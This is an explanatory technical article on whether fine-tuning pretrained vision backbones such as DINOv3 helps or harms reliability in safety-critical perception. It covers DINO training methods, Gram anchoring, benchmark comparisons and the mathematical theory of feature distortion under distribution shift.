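# Reliability of pretrained vision backbones under fine-tuning in safety-critical perception

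## What a pretrained vision backbone is and how it is reused

A pretrained vision backbone, or encoder, is a large neural network that turns an image into lists of numbers called features. Other software then works from these features instead of the raw pixels. One organisation trains the backbone on a very large collection of images, and many others download it and add a task-specific part called a head. The head turns features into the answer a job needs, such as a class, a box around an object, a mask or a distance. Driver assistance, medical imaging and industrial inspection all use systems of this kind.

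Many backbones are trained by self-supervised learning, which uses images without human labels. The learning signal comes from the images themselves, as Scardecchia explains in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025). One common method rewards the network for producing similar features from two different crops of the same photograph. Because the features are not trained for a particular task, they may be useful for many.

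Anyone who downloads a backbone has to decide whether to use it unchanged or train it further on their own data. Further training usually raises the score on similar data, but it is harder to determine whether it also makes the system more reliable.

Suppose a team wants software to label every pixel of a car's front-camera image as road, pavement, pedestrian, car and so on, a task called semantic segmentation. The team has a few thousand labelled street images, far too few to train a large network from scratch, so it downloads one of the pretrained encoders described in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025), Meta's successor to DINO and DINOv2. The flagship model has about 7 billion weights, but the team picks a smaller version, ViT-L, with about 300 million.

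### From image to features

ViT stands for vision transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The network begins by cutting the image into square patches. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches P pixels on a side, gives

N = HW / P²

patches. For a 512 × 512 image and 16-pixel patches, N is 1,024, in a grid of 32 by 32. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a linear map turns these into a vector of fixed width. In ViT-L that width also happens to be 1,024. The original design adds information about each patch's position at this stage, while DINOv3 supplies it later, inside the network's layers.

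The sequence also includes one extra vector, the class token, which does not correspond to any patch. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example with nine patches, in which ten vectors go in and ten come out. In each layer, every vector takes in a weighted mix of all the others. The output for a plain grey patch therefore depends on what surrounds it, so the same grey can be labelled as road in one place and pavement in another.

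The class token's final vector is a global feature for the whole image, and the other vectors are dense features, one per patch. Siméoni's team uses the global feature to classify images and the dense features to segment them. The road team needs the dense features. These are somewhat coarse, since a distant pedestrian can be narrower than a 16-pixel patch, and a larger head serves partly to recover that detail.

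### Four ways to reuse a backbone

The lightest option is to freeze the backbone, so that its weights stay fixed, and to train a single linear layer on its features. This is a linear probe. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), write the whole predictor as

f(x) = vᵀ g_B(x)

where g is the backbone with weights B, and v is the head. A linear probe keeps B at its downloaded value B₀ and trains only v. If the road team has 19 classes, its head has 19 × 1,024 = 19,456 weights, plus 19 offsets. The same layer scores every patch, and the software then enlarges the 32-by-32 grid of scores to the size of the image.

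A linear probe on a frozen backbone can already work well. On Cityscapes, a standard set of street scenes, Siméoni and colleagues report 81.1 mIoU for frozen DINOv3, against 75.6 for DINOv2. (mIoU, mean intersection over union, is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes.) However, the DINOv3 score is for the 7-billion-weight model, which needs about twenty times the computation of ViT-L on a 512 × 512 image. On ADE20k, a set of everyday scenes, ViT-L scores 54.9, against 55.9 for the larger model. If the gap is similar on street scenes, the road team loses little accuracy by choosing ViT-L.

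The team could also keep the backbone frozen and train a larger head, with many layers that can combine information across patches and from several depths of the backbone. With this head, the frozen 7-billion-weight model scores 86.1 on Cityscapes, or 86.7 when the system averages its predictions over several image scales. The best earlier system, which used a fine-tuned backbone, scored 86.3, or 87.0 with averaging.

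The gain from 81.1 to 86.1 may not be due to the larger head alone, because that head also worked on higher-resolution images and had prior training on two other segmentation datasets. The earlier system used a different backbone, so the near-tie with it doesn't show whether fine-tuning would improve DINOv3. Freezing the backbone can still leave many weights to train. A head of this design has 927 million, about three times as many as the whole of ViT-L.

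Parameter-efficient fine-tuning does alter the backbone, but through few trained weights. The best-known method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A transformer consists largely of weight matrices, each of which multiplies an input vector x. LoRA leaves such a matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that, as *BaRA* (2026) sets it out, the output becomes

y = (W + BA)x

(This B is part of LoRA and is unrelated to the backbone weights B above.) For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix W at rank 8, A has 8 rows and 1,024 columns and reduces the input to eight numbers. B has 1,024 rows and 8 columns and maps those eight numbers back to 1,024. Together they hold 2 × 8 × 1,024 = 16,384 trained weights, one sixty-fourth of the 1,048,576 in W. B usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) notes, so training begins with the downloaded network unchanged. After training, the team can add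 BA to W, and the adapted network then needs no extra computation to run.

The rank limits how many directions the update can act in but not how large it can be in those directions, and eight directions may be enough to change a layer's output substantially. Training few weights is therefore weak evidence that the features are unchanged.

Full fine-tuning trains all the weights in the backbone and head together, starting from B₀. Dosovitskiy and colleagues discard the head from pretraining, attach a new layer with all its weights set to zero, and train the whole network on the new task, often at a higher resolution. For the road team, this means adjusting some 300 million weights on a few thousand images. Each task that gets its own fine-tuning also needs a separate backbone. A frozen backbone can process each camera frame once and pass the features to separate heads for segmentation, detection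 and depth. Siméoni and colleagues count this saving in computation among the main advantages of keeping the backbone frozen.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

How these options compare depends on which images the team tests them on. Test images are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the task's training data, and out-of-distribution if they don't. For example, if all the team's labelled images show a few cities in dry daylight, new frames from the same cities, cameras and weather are in-distribution, while frames from a snowstorm are out-of-distribution.

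The reference point here is the task's own training data, which can be much narrower than the backbone's. DINOv3's pretraining data included a public collection of street-level photographs and well over a billion Instagram images, so it may contain many snowy streets even if the team has labelled none. Much of the appeal of a general backbone is that if its features for a snow-covered road resemble those for a dry one, a head trained only on dry roads may still get the snowy one right.

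Fine-tuning can spoil that resemblance. Kumar and colleagues compared it with linear probing on ten distribution shifts, using backbones older than DINOv3. Fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on familiar data, compared with 83% for linear probing, but only 59% on unfamiliar data, compared with 66%. They attribute the loss to feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes the backbone's features more for inputs like the fine-tuning data than for others.

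Unfamiliar inputs come in two kinds that call for different behaviour. Covariate shift is a change in how familiar things look. A pedestrian in snow or at night is still a pedestrian, and the right label is on the team's list, so accuracy is a sensible measure of how well the system performs. Semantic shift is the appearance of unknown kinds of object, such as a mattress in the lane when the list has no class for fallen cargo. No label on the list is right, so the best the system can do is signal that something is wrong. Real scenes can involve both (a mattress under snow), but it matters which one an experiment tested, because a method that helps a system recognise pedestrians in the dark may not help it flag a mattress.

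### Generality and task fit

A backbone can have high representation generality but poor task fit, although people often use "general" and "good" interchangeably. Representation generality is how well one frozen backbone serves many tasks and image domains with only small heads added. Task fit is how well its frozen features suit one particular task and one kind of image.

A backbone pretrained on photographs may lose information that matters in X-rays. Siméoni's team lists only Instagram posts and public photographic datasets as sources for DINOv3's pretraining. In an X-ray, brightness records how much radiation passed through the body, and the important finding may be a faint difference in grey or in fine texture. In the original DINO method, as Scardecchia describes it, the training software alters the brightness and colour of each crop, blurs some crops and partly inverts others, and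 trains the network to produce similar features regardless. This makes sense for everyday photographs, where a change in lighting doesn't change what an object is, but on X-rays it could teach the network to ignore the differences a radiologist is looking for. If so, no head could fully recover what the features have lost, and training the backbone further on X-rays might help a lot, however general it was.

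This argument rests on how the training works, and some results on medical images suggest otherwise. *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) cites SegDINO, a system with a frozen DINOv3 backbone and a light head, as state of the art on several types of medical image. Segmentation may be an easier test than diagnosis, since the edge of an organ looks more like the edge of an object in an ordinary photograph than a faint shadow does. Poor fit still needs to be checked for each kind of image and each task. *UltraBench 2* (2026) is designed to do this for ultrasound by both probing and fine-tuning four smaller DINOv3 models.

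The road team faces a similar problem with traffic signs. On a traffic-sign benchmark, a classifier using DINOv3's features gets 87.5% right, well above DINOv2's 78.2% but below the 94.8% of a rival backbone trained on images paired with text. Siméoni and colleagues attribute DINOv3's gap with the rival to the lack of text in its training, which makes it harder to learn what written characters mean. So although DINOv3 led their linear-probe comparison on street segmentation, it is a middling choice for reading street signs.

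### Why average accuracy is not enough

Perception is safety-critical when a wrong output can lead to injury or death if a machine or person, such as a braking system or a doctor, acts on it. For example, if a car's vision system labels a pedestrian as road, the planning software may not slow the car.

Such a system is usually judged by its average accuracy on held-out data from the same source as its fine-tuning data. That figure may not predict its accuracy on data from other sources. In an example from Kumar's team, a network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, scored 98% on new images from that set but 82% on STL, a different photograph collection.

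The average also hides which classes or groups the errors fall on. Because mIoU weights the 19 classes equally, a new version of the road system could lose 19 points on pedestrians, gain just over one point on each of the other classes, and keep the same mIoU. An average can hide differences between places and groups of people in the same way. In a fairness test by Siméoni's team, DINOv3 scored 90.9 on images from the high-income group and 69.6 on images from the low-income group. It scored 90.7 for Europe and 76.7 for Africa.

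A planner that slows down when the perception system reports low confidence needs that confidence to match how often the system is right, a property called calibration. Two systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly in calibration, since one may report high confidence in the mistakes it makes while the other reports low confidence.

### The claim at issue

Many arguments for frozen backbones draw on the intuition that the more general a representation is, the less fine-tuning helps and the more it can harm. If the features already separate pedestrians from pavement in all weathers, fine-tuning on a few thousand dry-weather images adds little and may damage them.

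One half of the claim could be true without the other. Fine-tuning a very general backbone might bring almost no gain and still do no harm, for instance if the training barely changes the weights. The X-ray case also suggests that the gain may depend more on how well the backbone's features suit the task than on how general the backbone is. If full fine-tuning improved a very general backbone's performance on both familiar and unfamiliar data, that would count against the claim, especially if its frozen features already suited the task.

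Several kinds of evidence are relevant, and they are not interchangeable. Developers' reports cover the most tasks, but developers have a stake in the result and often compare whole systems that differ in many ways at once. Mathematical analyses can show why fine-tuning does damage, but they use networks much simpler than real ones. Controlled experiments are the most direct test because they hold the backbone fixed and vary only how it is adapted. Driving tests add real cities, weather and darkness. Measurements of uncertainty cover what accuracy leaves out, and attack tests show what happens when someone deliberately tries to make the system fail. Safety standards set out what a manufacturer has to demonstrate before any of these results can count towards putting a car on the road, but they provide no measurements of their own.

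## The developers' reports on DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3

Meta has released three generations of DINO backbones, and its researchers published a report on each. The reports explain the training method and give the first scores for frozen and fine-tuned use. Meta AI's *Introducing DINOv3*, the project page for the latest release, also lists the three generations.

| | DINO (2021) | DINOv2 (2023) | DINOv3 (2025) |
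|---|---|---|---|
| Largest vision transformer | 85 million weights | 1.1 billion | 6.7 billion |
| Main pretraining images | 1.28 million (ImageNet) | 142 million, curated | 1,689 million, curated |
| Training signal | Whole image | Whole image and patches | The same, plus Gram anchoring |

### Self-distillation

In ordinary distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger, already trained "teacher". Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, had no trained teacher, so they built one from the student. The two networks have the same architecture and start with the same weights.

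For each image, the software makes two large crops, which typically cover more than half of it, and several small ones. The student processes all the crops, while the teacher processes only the large ones. The student is trained to match the teacher's output for a large crop when its own input is a different crop, often a small one. If the small crop shows a wheel and the large one a whole car, the student can only match that output by treating the wheel as part of a car. Removing the small crops lowered linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 76.1% to 72.5%.

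Each network has a temporary head that produces K scores. These don't correspond to named classes. A softmax turns the scores g(1), ..., g(K) into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(g(i)/τ) / Σₖ exp(g(k)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. For each pair of crops, the loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities P_t and the student's P_s:

L = −Σᵢ P_t(i) log P_s(i)

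Training reduces this loss by changing the student's weights θ_s only. The teacher's weights θ_t follow as a moving average:

θ_t ← λθ_t + (1 − λ)θ_s

λ starts at 0.996, so at first the teacher moves 0.4% of the way towards the student at each step, and it rises to 1 by the end. The averaging smooths out the student's fluctuations, and the teacher stayed more accurate than the student throughout training. Caron and colleagues tested several teachers by giving each image the label of its nearest neighbours in feature space. When the teacher was a plain copy of the current student, accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. A teacher taken from the previous epoch (one pass through the data) gave 66.6%, and the moving average 72.8%.

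The 0.1% result is a case of collapse, in which both networks produce the same output for every image and so agree perfectly without learning anything. This can happen if one of the K outputs dominates for every image or if all K become equal.

DINO prevents collapse with two operations on the teacher's output, centring and sharpening. Centring subtracts a running average of the teacher's recent scores, so an output that is high for every image loses its advantage. Centring alone pushes the outputs towards being equal, so sharpening counters this by giving the teacher a lower temperature than the student. The teacher's temperature starts at 0.04, and the student's is 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, two outputs with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 split their combined probability 73% to 27%, but at 0.04 they split it 92% to 8%. When Caron's team removed either operation, training collapsed.

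The trained network also learned to locate objects, although the loss has no term for outlines. Masks made from its attention weights scored 45.9 for overlap with the true objects, compared with 27.3 for the same architecture trained on labels. Scardecchia counts discovering such properties among the paper's important contributions. These properties are one reason to expect a frozen DINO backbone to be useful for segmentation as well as classification.

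### Patches and curated data in DINOv2

DINO's loss uses only the class token, so the patch features improve only as a by-product. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) added a second loss for the patches, taken from an earlier method called iBOT. During training, some patches are hidden from the student but not from the teacher, and the student has to predict the teacher's output for each hidden patch from what surrounds it. Removing only this loss lowered the linear-probe score on ADE20k from 47.1 to 44.2 mIoU and ImageNet accuracy by half a point.

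Another added term spreads apart the features of different images. It had little effect on segmentation but raised a landmark-retrieval score from 55.6 to 63.9. A short final phase at higher resolution helped with small objects.

Oquab's team also changed the training data. Earlier attempts to train on large unfiltered collections had usually produced worse features, so the team looked for a way to select images without labels. They started with 1.2 billion images from the web, removed near-duplicates, and used an existing self-supervised network to find the images that most resembled those in a list of public datasets. These, together with some of the public datasets, made up the 142 million training images.

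To test the curation, the team trained the same model on 142 million images drawn at random from the same web pool. On iNaturalist 2018, which covers plant and animal species, the model scored 82.3% with the curated data and 68.0% with the random data. The gap was about as large on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. But on ADE20k, the random data did slightly better, 48.5 against 47.7. Curation may therefore help a backbone distinguish kinds of object without improving its dense features.

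The smaller DINOv2 models are distilled from the 1.1-billion-parameter model, which is kept fixed as the teacher. A distilled ViT-L reached 86.3% on ImageNet, against 84.5% for one trained from scratch, and did better on all twelve benchmarks.

### Why dense features decayed

For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues began with about 17 billion Instagram images. They used DINOv2's features to group the images into clusters, and sampled across the clusters so that very common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. This left 1,689 million images. They also kept the training settings constant, instead of lowering the learning rate towards a planned end point as is usual, so that training could run for as long as the results kept improving.

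Classification kept improving through a million training steps, but segmentation peaked at about 200,000 steps and then declined, both in a model of DINOv2's size and in the 6.7-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, segmentation ended below its early level.

To find the cause, Siméoni's team measured how similar the features of one patch in an image were to those of every other patch. At 200,000 steps, the similar patches formed a clean region, such as the rest of the same object. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches also scored as similar. Over the same period, the patch features became more like the class token.

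A possible explanation is that the image-level loss trains the network to identify what the whole image shows, and attention can spread that information to every patch. As training goes on, each patch can carry more about the scene and less about its own location. This does not harm classification, but a segmentation head can no longer separate a pedestrian from the road behind if both patches mostly encode "street". The patch-level loss counteracts this, but Siméoni and colleagues found that the image-level loss came to dominate as training continued. They observed these changes together, which makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it.

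The decay appears in long training runs of models larger than ViT-L. The road team from the earlier example would not have encountered it when training its own ViT-L, but it would have damaged the large teacher from which DINOv3's ViT-L is distilled. Anyone who monitored only classification accuracy would have missed the decay.

### Gram anchoring

The remedy is to keep an early copy of the model, from before the decay, and hold the current model to the same pattern of similarities between patches. Suppose an image has P patches, and each patch has a feature vector with d numbers, scaled to length 1. Stack the student's vectors as the rows of a matrix X_S, and the early model's as the rows of X_G. The product X Xᵀ, called a Gram matrix, then contains the similarity of every pair of patches. The loss is

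L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²_F

where the subscript F means that the differences between matching entries are squared and added up.

For example, three patches in the early model could have the two-dimensional features (1, 0) for road, (0.8, 0.6) for pavement and (0, 1) for pedestrian. After long training, the road and pavement features are unchanged, but the pedestrian feature has moved to (0.6, 0.8), closer to both.

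| Pair | Similarity in early model | Similarity now | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road and pavement | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Road and pedestrian | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Pavement and pedestrian | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.1296 |

Each pair appears twice in the matrix, and the diagonal entries are 1 in both models, so the loss is 2 × (0.36 + 0.1296) ≈ 0.98. To reduce it, training has to make the pedestrian patch less similar to the other two again.

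Now suppose instead that all three early vectors rotate by 90 degrees, so that road becomes (0, 1), pavement (−0.6, 0.8) and pedestrian (−1, 0). Every feature has changed, but the three similarities are still 0.8, 0 and 0.6, and the loss is zero. The features can therefore keep developing as long as the similarities between patches stay the same. However, this means Gram anchoring does not protect an already trained head. A linear head that had learned to classify (0, 1) as pedestrian would now apply that label to the road. This does no harm in pretraining, since users train their heads afterwards.

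Siméoni and colleagues added the loss only after a million steps, and it repaired patch features that had already degraded. Most of the improvement on dense tasks came within 10,000 steps of adding it. The linear-probe score on ADE20k rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and then to 55.7 when the early model received images at twice the resolution, which produces smoother features. ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. An early model from step 100,000 worked about as well as one from step 200,000, but one from step 1,000,000 was worse because its patch features had degraded.

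The team then distilled the large model into a family of models with 21 million to 840 million weights. The 840-million-weight version performs almost as well as its teacher. The decay didn't return during distillation, so the team left Gram anchoring out of that stage.

### Frozen and fine-tuned scores

The first two reports include a direct comparison, in which the same kind of backbone is both frozen and fine-tuned on ImageNet.

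| Backbone | Linear probe | Fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT-S, 16-pixel patches | 77.0% | 81.5% | 4.5 |
| DINO, ViT-B, 16-pixel patches | 78.2% | 82.8% | 4.6 |
| DINOv2, ViT-g, 224-pixel images | 86.5% | 88.5% | 2.0 |
| DINOv2, ViT-g, 448-pixel images | 86.7% | 88.9% | 2.2 |

The gain from fine-tuning is less than half as large for DINOv2 as for DINO, which is consistent with the claim about generality. Part of the drop is because DINOv2 has fewer errors left to correct. The models differ much less in the share of errors that fine-tuning removed, which was about 21% for DINO's ViT-B and 15 to 17% for DINOv2. The two teams also used different fine-tuning recipes. Oquab and colleagues ran theirs as a quick check without adjusting its settings, and expected that further tuning would raise the fine-tuned score. They concluded that fine-tuning DINOv2 "is optional", which is reasonable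 for ImageNet, though an extra two points could matter elsewhere.

ImageNet is also an unusual test, because both backbones had already trained on its images without the labels. DINO gained at least three times as much from fine-tuning on two datasets further from its pretraining data. Caron's team fine-tuned the ViT-B to 72.6% accuracy on iNaturalist 2018 and 93.0% on a set of car models. Oquab's team later tested a frozen DINO ViT-B on the same two datasets and got 59.6% and 76.6%. The frozen model used smaller patches, which usually help, so the gains of 13 and 16 points are probably underestimates. The larger gains on these datasets suggest that task fit matters at least as much as generality.

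Frozen DINOv2 scores 81.6% on iNaturalist and 91.4% on the car dataset, close to or better than fine-tuned DINO. Some of the adaptation to cars may have happened during pretraining, because the car dataset was among those used to select pretraining images, and a million images were selected for their similarity to it. iNaturalist was not used this way, yet frozen accuracy on it rose by 22 points, so retrieval of matching images can't be the whole explanation. A factory with an unusual inspection camera is closer to the iNaturalist case, since nobody selected pretraining images to resemble its own.

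Neither of these comparisons shows whether fine-tuning did any harm. Oquab's team tested DINOv2 with a frozen backbone on altered and difficult versions of ImageNet, and it scored 75.9% on ImageNet-A, compared with 41.5% for iBOT. They did not test the fine-tuned model on these datasets, so its two-point gain on ordinary ImageNet may have come with either a loss or a gain on the harder images.

For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues mostly keep the backbone frozen and compare the whole system with the best fine-tuned systems built on other backbones. On COCO, a standard object-detection benchmark, a frozen DINOv3 with a 100-million-weight detection head reached 66.1 mAP (mean average precision, a score for finding and correctly labelling objects), compared with 66.0 for the best fine-tuned system in the comparison. On ADE20k, with the 927-million-weight head described earlier, the frozen system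 scored 63.0 mIoU, the same as the best fine-tuned system. Both DINOv3 scores were obtained by averaging predictions over several versions of each image.

These results, like the near-tie on Cityscapes, don't show whether fine-tuning would improve DINOv3 itself. The team also trained the detection head on a larger set of labelled images before training it on COCO, and describes this as common practice.

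The results on COCO-O, which has the same object classes as COCO under six kinds of distribution shift, are more interesting for reliability. Without averaging, the frozen DINOv3 system led a fine-tuned rival by only 0.3 points on COCO (65.6 against 65.3) but by 2.4 on COCO-O (66.4 against 64.0). This pattern would appear if freezing preserves robustness, but also if DINOv3 were simply the more robust backbone. It may well be, since it has nearly four times as many weights as the rival's backbone.

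In the depth-estimation test, Siméoni's team replaced the fine-tuned DINOv2 in Depth Anything V2, a system that estimates distance from a single image, with a frozen DINOv3 and trained on the same synthetic images. The average relative error fell from 7.5% to 7.3% on KITTI, a dataset of real driving scenes, and from 13.1% to 5.4% on ETH3D. The new system also had a larger backbone and head and worked at a higher resolution, so the improvement can't be credited to freezing.

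The team did fine-tune DINOv3 in one experiment, using VGGT, a system that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from several views. VGGT normally fine-tunes a DINOv2 ViT-L. When the team fine-tuned a DINOv3 ViT-L in its place, a camera-position score rose from 85.3 to 86.3, and the other tasks improved as well. DINOv3 is evidently a good starting point for further training, but without a frozen version of the same system for comparison, it is unclear how much that training contributed.

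Meta AI advises users to adapt DINOv3 by training a lightweight adapter on a small amount of labelled data. The results with frozen features support trying this first. The project page gives no guidance for tasks on which the frozen features perform poorly.

### Masked autoencoders and image-text encoders

A masked autoencoder learns by predicting the pixels in missing parts of an image. Its frozen features are much less useful than DINO's. *Stare at What You See* (2022) collects published ImageNet linear-probe scores for ViT-B models, including 68.0% for the masked autoencoder and 78.2% for DINO. Predicting pixels rewards the network for tracking colour and texture, so its features may contain information about object classes in a form that a single linear layer can't extract.

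Fine-tuning largely closes the gap between masked autoencoders and DINOv2. In Oquab's tests on ADE20k, a masked autoencoder scored 33.3 mIoU with a frozen backbone and a linear probe, and 53.6 with full fine-tuning and a larger head. The larger head accounts for some of that rise. Frozen DINOv2 scored 53.0 with an enhanced linear probe.

The backbone that is less useful when frozen gains more from fine-tuning, which is consistent with the claim at issue. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) reports that linear-probe accuracy and fine-tuned accuracy are largely uncorrelated. A team that ranks backbones by their frozen scores and then fine-tunes the winner may therefore choose the wrong one.

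Image-text encoders learn by matching photographs to their captions. One of the strongest is Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report large improvements over its predecessor in locating objects and in dense prediction. In Siméoni's comparison, SigLIP 2 reached 89.1% linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, slightly above DINOv3's 88.4%, but scored 64.8 mIoU on Cityscapes against DINOv3's 81.1.

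Captions probably explain much of this difference. A caption may mention a cyclist but is unlikely to describe where the kerb runs, so training on captions does little to preserve that detail. The two backbones would look equally general if tested only on classification. A claim that one is more general therefore needs to specify the tasks, which for the road team should be mostly dense ones.

Within the DINO family, a newer backbone can be worse than an older one at some tasks. In a test of finding objects without labels, the original DINO scored 61.1, DINOv2 55.6 and DINOv3 66.1. Siméoni and colleagues partly attribute DINOv2's drop to artefacts in its dense features. The smallest DINOv3 model, ViT-S, is also slightly worse than its DINOv2 counterpart at tracking objects in video and at matching the same part across different objects.

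### What the developers' comparisons leave open

Size, data and training method all changed between generations, so the reports don't show how much each contributed. Size alone doesn't guarantee better dense features. Web-DINO, another group's attempt to scale DINOv2's method to 7 billion weights, scored 68.3 on Cityscapes in Siméoni's tests, while the much smaller DINOv2 scored 75.6. Among ViT-L models, DINOv3 scored 54.9 on ADE20k and DINOv2 scored 48.8, but DINOv3 learned from a larger teacher and more data, so the difference can't be attributed to a single cause.

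The developers also chose the tests and procedures, and the procedures affect the scores. Oquab's team reported 71.3 for DINOv2 on Cityscapes with a linear probe. Siméoni's team got 75.6 using a later version of DINOv2 and their own procedure. Comparing DINOv3's 81.1 with the first figure gives a gain of almost 10 points, but the like-for-like gain is 5.5. Scores from different reports should not be compared without checking the set-up, and independent comparisons of the two generations are more useful here than another developer's table.

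### Overlap between pretraining and test images

Many of the test images resemble the backbones' pretraining images. According to Oquab and colleagues' counts, about 79% of DINOv2's 142 million images either belong to ImageNet or were chosen from the web pool because they resembled ImageNet pictures. For DINOv3, a tenth of the training batches consisted only of images from the 1,000-class ImageNet training set, which amounts to about 320 passes through the set over the first million steps.

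One of Oquab's experiments indicates how much such overlap matters. The team pretrained one model on the full 22,000-class version of ImageNet and another on the same data without the classes used in the standard test. Removing those classes lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on the standard test, from 85.9% to 85.3%, but by 3.2 points on the harder photographs of ImageNet-A. Overlap may therefore raise scores on difficult images, which people often read as evidence of robustness, more than it raises the standard score.

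The street scenes overlap too. DINOv2's pretraining data included 1.4 million images from Mapillary Street-level Sequences, a public collection that DINOv3 also used. Oquab's team used the training images of Cityscapes and KITTI to find similar images on the web, and added a million for each dataset. They removed near-duplicates of the benchmarks' test images from the web pool, so pretraining should not have included the test images themselves. It could still have included other images of similar streets, or perhaps of the same streets.

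A city missing from the road team's labelled images may therefore still appear in the backbone's pretraining data, like the snowy streets discussed earlier. A good test result in that city would be weaker evidence of how the model performs on a road, with a camera or in weather missing from both datasets.

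## Mathematical analysis of when fine-tuning damages good features

The developers mostly tested their fine-tuned backbones on familiar images, so they don't explain in their reports how fine-tuning could make a backbone worse on unfamiliar ones. Kumar and colleagues worked out one way this can happen, in a network simple enough to analyse exactly. Their theory is the main mathematical argument against fine-tuning a good backbone, and it depends heavily on how they define "good".

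### A network with two linear layers

The model keeps the form introduced earlier, a head v on top of a backbone with weights B, but makes the backbone linear:

f(x) = vᵀBx

The input x has d numbers, B reduces them to k features, and v combines the features into one prediction. Kumar's team considers sizes such as d = 10,000 and k = 100. The correct answer has the same form, y = v⋆ᵀB⋆x, where B⋆ extracts the ideal features and v⋆ is the ideal head. The same B⋆ and v⋆ apply to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For the road team, this means assuming that one set of features and one head could handle both dry and snowy streets.

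Fine-tuning reduces the squared error on the training inputs x₁, ..., xₙ. The gradient for the backbone is

∇_B L = 2 Σᵢ (vᵀBxᵢ − yᵢ) v xᵢᵀ

Every term in the update ends in a training input xᵢᵀ. If a direction u is orthogonal to all the training inputs, then xᵢᵀu = 0 for every i, so the update leaves Bu, the pretrained features for u, unchanged. The features for the training inputs do change, and this mismatch is called feature distortion.

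Training inputs and unfamiliar inputs share one head. During fine-tuning, the head adjusts to the altered features of the training inputs, but the features of unfamiliar inputs stay the same. Predictions on unfamiliar inputs can therefore get worse. A linear probe avoids this mismatch because it leaves all the features unchanged.

### A worked example in two dimensions

The arithmetic below is an illustration made for this explanation. Kumar's paper has a similar example, drawn as a diagram without numbers.

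Suppose each input has two coordinates and the backbone computes a single feature. The correct answer is the sum of the coordinates, so the true weights are w = (1, 1). The only training input is (1, 0), with target 1, and the head starts at 0. The test input is (0, 1), which is at right angles to the training input and whose correct answer is also 1.

Let the backbone start with perfect features, (0.707, 0.707), which point in the same direction as the truth. A linear probe needs 0.707v = 1, so v = 1.414. On the test input it predicts 1.414 × 0.707 = 1, which is correct.

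Fine-tuning can change the backbone's first weight, b, but not its second, because the training input is zero there. The head and b follow

dv/dt = −2(vb − 1)b  and  db/dt = −2(vb − 1)v

Multiplying the left equation by v and the right one by b gives the same result, so v² − b² stays constant throughout training. It starts at 0 − 0.5, so b² = v² + 0.5. Training ends when vb = 1, and solving v²(v² + 0.5) = 1 gives v ≈ 0.88 and b ≈ 1.13. The network gets the training input right but predicts 0.88 × 0.707 ≈ 0.62 on the test input. Because b grew, training ended with the head v well below 1.414, the value required for a correct test prediction with the second weight unchanged.

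With poor features, (0.2, 0.98), the same fine-tuning procedure on the same data helps instead of doing harm. The probe has to set v = 5 to compensate for the weak first weight, and it predicts 4.9 on the test input. Fine-tuning ends with v ≈ 0.99 and b ≈ 1.01 and predicts about 0.97.

That success was partly luck, because the training data contain no information about the second coordinate and the weight that fine-tuning left alone, 0.98, was already close to the correct value of 1. If that weight had been −0.98, fine-tuning would have predicted −0.97.

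### The lower bound

Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 extends the case of good features to any number of dimensions. If the training inputs span m directions, with m smaller than d − k, the error on unfamiliar data satisfies

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) × [ (cos θ_max / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ]

where L_ood is the average squared error.

| Term | Meaning | Effect on the guaranteed error |
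|---|---|---|
| ε | Feature error: how far the pretrained B₀ may be from B⋆, after the best rotation | A larger ε lowers it |
| φ | Initial head error: how badly the starting head v₀ matches v⋆ | A larger φ raises it |
| θ_max | Largest angle between the directions the backbone responds to and the directions absent from the training data | A larger angle lowers it |
| σ_min(Σ) | How strongly the unfamiliar inputs are present in their weakest direction | A larger value scales the whole bound up |
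| k and ‖w⋆‖ | Number of features, and overall size of the true relation | More features lower it |

The head error φ, defined by φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²|, is zero if the head starts at its ideal value. The cosine is zero if one of the backbone's directions lies in the span of the training data, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

The proof shows that the fine-tuned model gets some inputs wrong whether or not its head gets close to the ideal head v⋆. In directions absent from the training data, the features never change, so the head can do well there only if it is close to v⋆. But the head and the backbone change together, as v and b did in the example, so by the time the head has moved far, the features of the training inputs have also changed and v⋆ no longer suits them. This argument applies at every point in training, so stopping early doesn't avoid the problem.

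As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the ratio of the linear probe's error to fine-tuning's error on unfamiliar data tends to zero. On familiar data, fine-tuning does better whenever the features are imperfect, because it can adjust them to fit.

In the worked example with perfect features, the formula guarantees an error of at least 0.24, and the actual error was 0.38. The example has m = d − k = 1, just outside the theorem's conditions, but the bound still holds. With the poor features, ε is about 0.58 and the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

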